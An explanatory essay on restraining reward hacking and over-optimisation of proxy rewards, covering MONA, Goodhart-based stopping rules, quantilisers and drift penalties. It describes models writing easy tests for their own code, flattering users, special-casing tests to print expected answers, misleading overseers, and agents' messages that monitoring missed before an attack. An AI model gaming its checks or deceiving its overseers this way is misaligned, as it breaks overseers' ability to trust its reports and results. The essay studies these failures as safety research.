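A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained ordinarily, but it won't always perform worse. When a model had to write its own tests for its code, ordinary training led it to write very easy ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, according to tests it hadn't written. MONA does reduce performance when the reward is accurate and the best strategy is one that people don't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion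 Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer. An agent could still mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for current systems and said they would improve monitoring first. The next year, people at OpenAI saw some of the agents' messages weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but didn't realise what they meant, so monitoring may be less reliable than that advice assumes.

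Competition would help MONA where customers can see that an ordinary model's scores are inflated. If they can't, they will choose the model with the higher scores.

### When to stop optimising

Developers could optimise less instead of shortening the horizon, much as employers pay a fixed wage when a bonus would distort the work, but they would need to know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why optimising a proxy measure first improves performance on the true goal and then worsens it.

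Each way of behaving can be described by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours fill a region with flat sides. Expected reward changes at a constant rate in any direction, so every reward has a direction in which it rises fastest.

In a field where the proxy rises fastest to the east and the goal rises fastest 40° north of east, each metre you walk east adds 1 to the proxy and cos 40° = 0.77 to the goal. Then you reach a fence that runs 65° south of east. The proxy now rises fastest along the fence, by cos 65° = 0.42 per metre. But that direction is 105° from the goal's, so each metre changes the goal by cos 105° = −0.26. If the fence had run only 30° south of east, both would have kept rising. Each further fence turns you further from east, so the goal becomes more likely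 to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of situations. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. We can't infer from this how often real proxies fail, because the researchers made theirs by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions. A fall from the peak also doesn't mean the agent did worse at the end than at the start.

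Agents with shorter horizons over-optimised slightly less. The average fall on the researchers' fitted line was about 1% of the possible range for the most patient agents and 0.3% for the least patient. But the discount factor explained no more than about 1% of the variation, so a shorter horizon did little to reduce over-optimisation in these worlds.

Their stopping rule does prevent it. If θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal, and the proxy rises by 1 per metre in its steepest direction, the rule is to stop when the proxy rises by less than sin θ per metre. Your path is then more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, so it could be more than 90° from the goal's. In the example, θ is 40° and sin θ is 0.64, so you walk east but stop at the fence, where the proxy would rise by only 0.42 per metre.

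The rule worked in every experiment, but it is very cautious. If you know only that the goal is within 40° of east, it might be 40° *south* of east, in which case following the fence would have raised it by 0.91 per metre. On average, stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind of world. The median loss was about 0.1% in random networks, but over 40% in grids where the agent had to get past a cliff.

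Developers also need to know the angle θ. If they underestimate it, the result can be as bad as if they had never stopped optimising. They might estimate it by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour, but a company racing its rivals has reason to choose a low estimate. In about four-fifths of the experiments, the true reward did not fall with further optimisation, so a rival that ignored the stopping rule would usually have had a better product as well as a higher score.

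### Choosing at random from the better options

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* as a way to limit harm without knowing how the proxy relates to the goal. It starts from a distribution of options that people trust, such as the plans a careful employee might suggest. It then ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of option *a* in the trusted distribution and *h*(*a*) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantiliser picks only from a fraction *q* of the distribution, so it makes each option at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most

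Σ [*p*(*a*)/*q*] *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)*h*(*a*),

which is 1/*q* times the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

Suppose an employee is equally likely to suggest any of 10,000 plans, and the one with the highest score would be a disaster. A machine that maximises the score will always choose it. A quantiliser with *q* = 1% picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the disaster, which is 100 times the employee's 0.01%. The best-of-*n* method that Gao and colleagues studied similarly makes no answer more than *n* times as likely, because it can choose only from the *n* answers it draws.

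The guarantee provides little protection if the trusted distribution is already dangerous, and it weakens when the machine makes many decisions. If *q* is 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful plan that needs all ten steps could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing once between complete ten-step plans limits the factor to 10. A quantiliser is also unlikely to find a brilliant plan that a person would suggest once in a billion times, unless *q* is so small that the bound is too loose to be useful.

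Competition would push *q* down, since a smaller *q* produces higher scores. If scores follow a bell curve, reducing *q* from 1% to 0.01% raises the average score of the chosen option from about 2.7 to 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, while allowing a hundred times as much harm. If scores have a heavy tail, with the chance of exceeding a high score falling with the cube of the score, the same change multiplies the average by about 4.6. The incentive to reduce *q* is therefore strongest when scores have a heavy tail, which is also when the highest scores may be the least reliable.

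### Penalties for drifting

Developers of language models often use a different restraint. They train the model to maximise

average score − β × drift,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping early.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when the errors in the score have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, so one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. If the model learns to give such an answer once in every thousand attempts, its average score rises by at least about 1,000. The drift is only about 0.034, less than a fifth of the drift from picking the better of two answers. However large β is, the gain in score outweighs the penalty if these rare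 answers score high enough. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the model's answers are no better on average than before.

The penalty fails here because the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. The extreme answers are 10¹⁵ times likelier, but the natural logarithm of that is only about 35, and they appear once in a thousand attempts, so they add only about 0.035 to the drift. With a bell curve, answers that score above 10 are so rare that giving one once in a thousand attempts adds about 0.045 to the drift and only about 0.01 to the average score. The drift also grows faster than the score as answers get more extreme, so extreme answers stop being worthwhile.

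A quantiliser with *q* = 1% would make no answer more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This limit matters if a rare answer is dangerous, because even one harmful act in a thousand could be far too many. But the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly seemed to have light tails, so their theorem describes a possible failure that nobody has yet shown in practice.

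In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the ratio itself and then subtracts 1. In the heavy-tailed example, the divergence is about a trillion. They also compare how often the agent reaches each situation, not just what it does there, because a driver who steers very slightly further left at every moment hardly changes his actions but soon leaves the road.

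Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of *r* under the reference behaviour, and training raises the proxy by *g* standard deviations. The goal then rises by at least

[*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)] / *r*

standard deviations. The square root is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the goal could have contributed. With *r* = 0.8 and *g* = 2, a χ² of 4 guarantees a rise of at least 1, but a χ² of 16 guarantees nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one in several settings, including training a language model on human feedback. Developers still need reference behaviour that is reasonably good, and the penalty discourages anything very different from it.

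Competition has helped spread drift penalties, because a chatbot trained without one can soon produce answers that users dislike. But competition can also lead developers to drop the penalties. DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason, omits the penalty because such models need to move far from where they started.

### Changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse

All these methods require some knowledge in advance, such as the angle between the proxy and the goal or a distribution that is safe to copy. Neth considers two options for people without this knowledge, which are to replace the proxy whenever it begins to fail or to stop optimising when things get worse.

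Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that changing the proxy can work perfectly under strong assumptions. The proxy must always include the feature where a little more of the budget would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and all other features must stay constant. On their imaginary website, if advertising revenue is at 7 and community wellbeing is at 1, a little more of users' attention does seven times as much good when given to wellbeing as when given to revenue. The machine should trade revenue for wellbeing until a different pair of features has the most and least to gain. As Neth objects, this requires people to measure every feature and how much it matters, and the designers had left wellbeing out because they couldn't measure it. Using several proxies at once helps, but they could all miss the same thing.

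Stopping when things get worse requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving. It limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a good result, since things may get worse immediately. With an AI system, stopping also requires that the system let people switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

His main objection is that people may not notice the harm, or may notice it too late. In his example with two features, the total rises from 6 to 6.58 before it starts to fall. If people learn each total one stage late, they still see 6.58 when the real total is back at 6. By the time they see the first fall, the total is 5.17, which is lower than if they had never started.

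They also have to work out what caused the fall. Optimisation may be helping while something unrelated does more harm, or a lucky change may hide the damage it does. At Fort Benning, nobody could separate the effects of the pig bounty from those of the end of a drought.

Neth mentions that an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy. Competition can be another reason. A company that stops when it first suspects harm loses business immediately, while a rival that waits for proof keeps earning. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents that had come to light within weeks or months. If the harm took ten years to appear, the cautious company might have to survive ten years at a disadvantage before anyone could show that it had been right.
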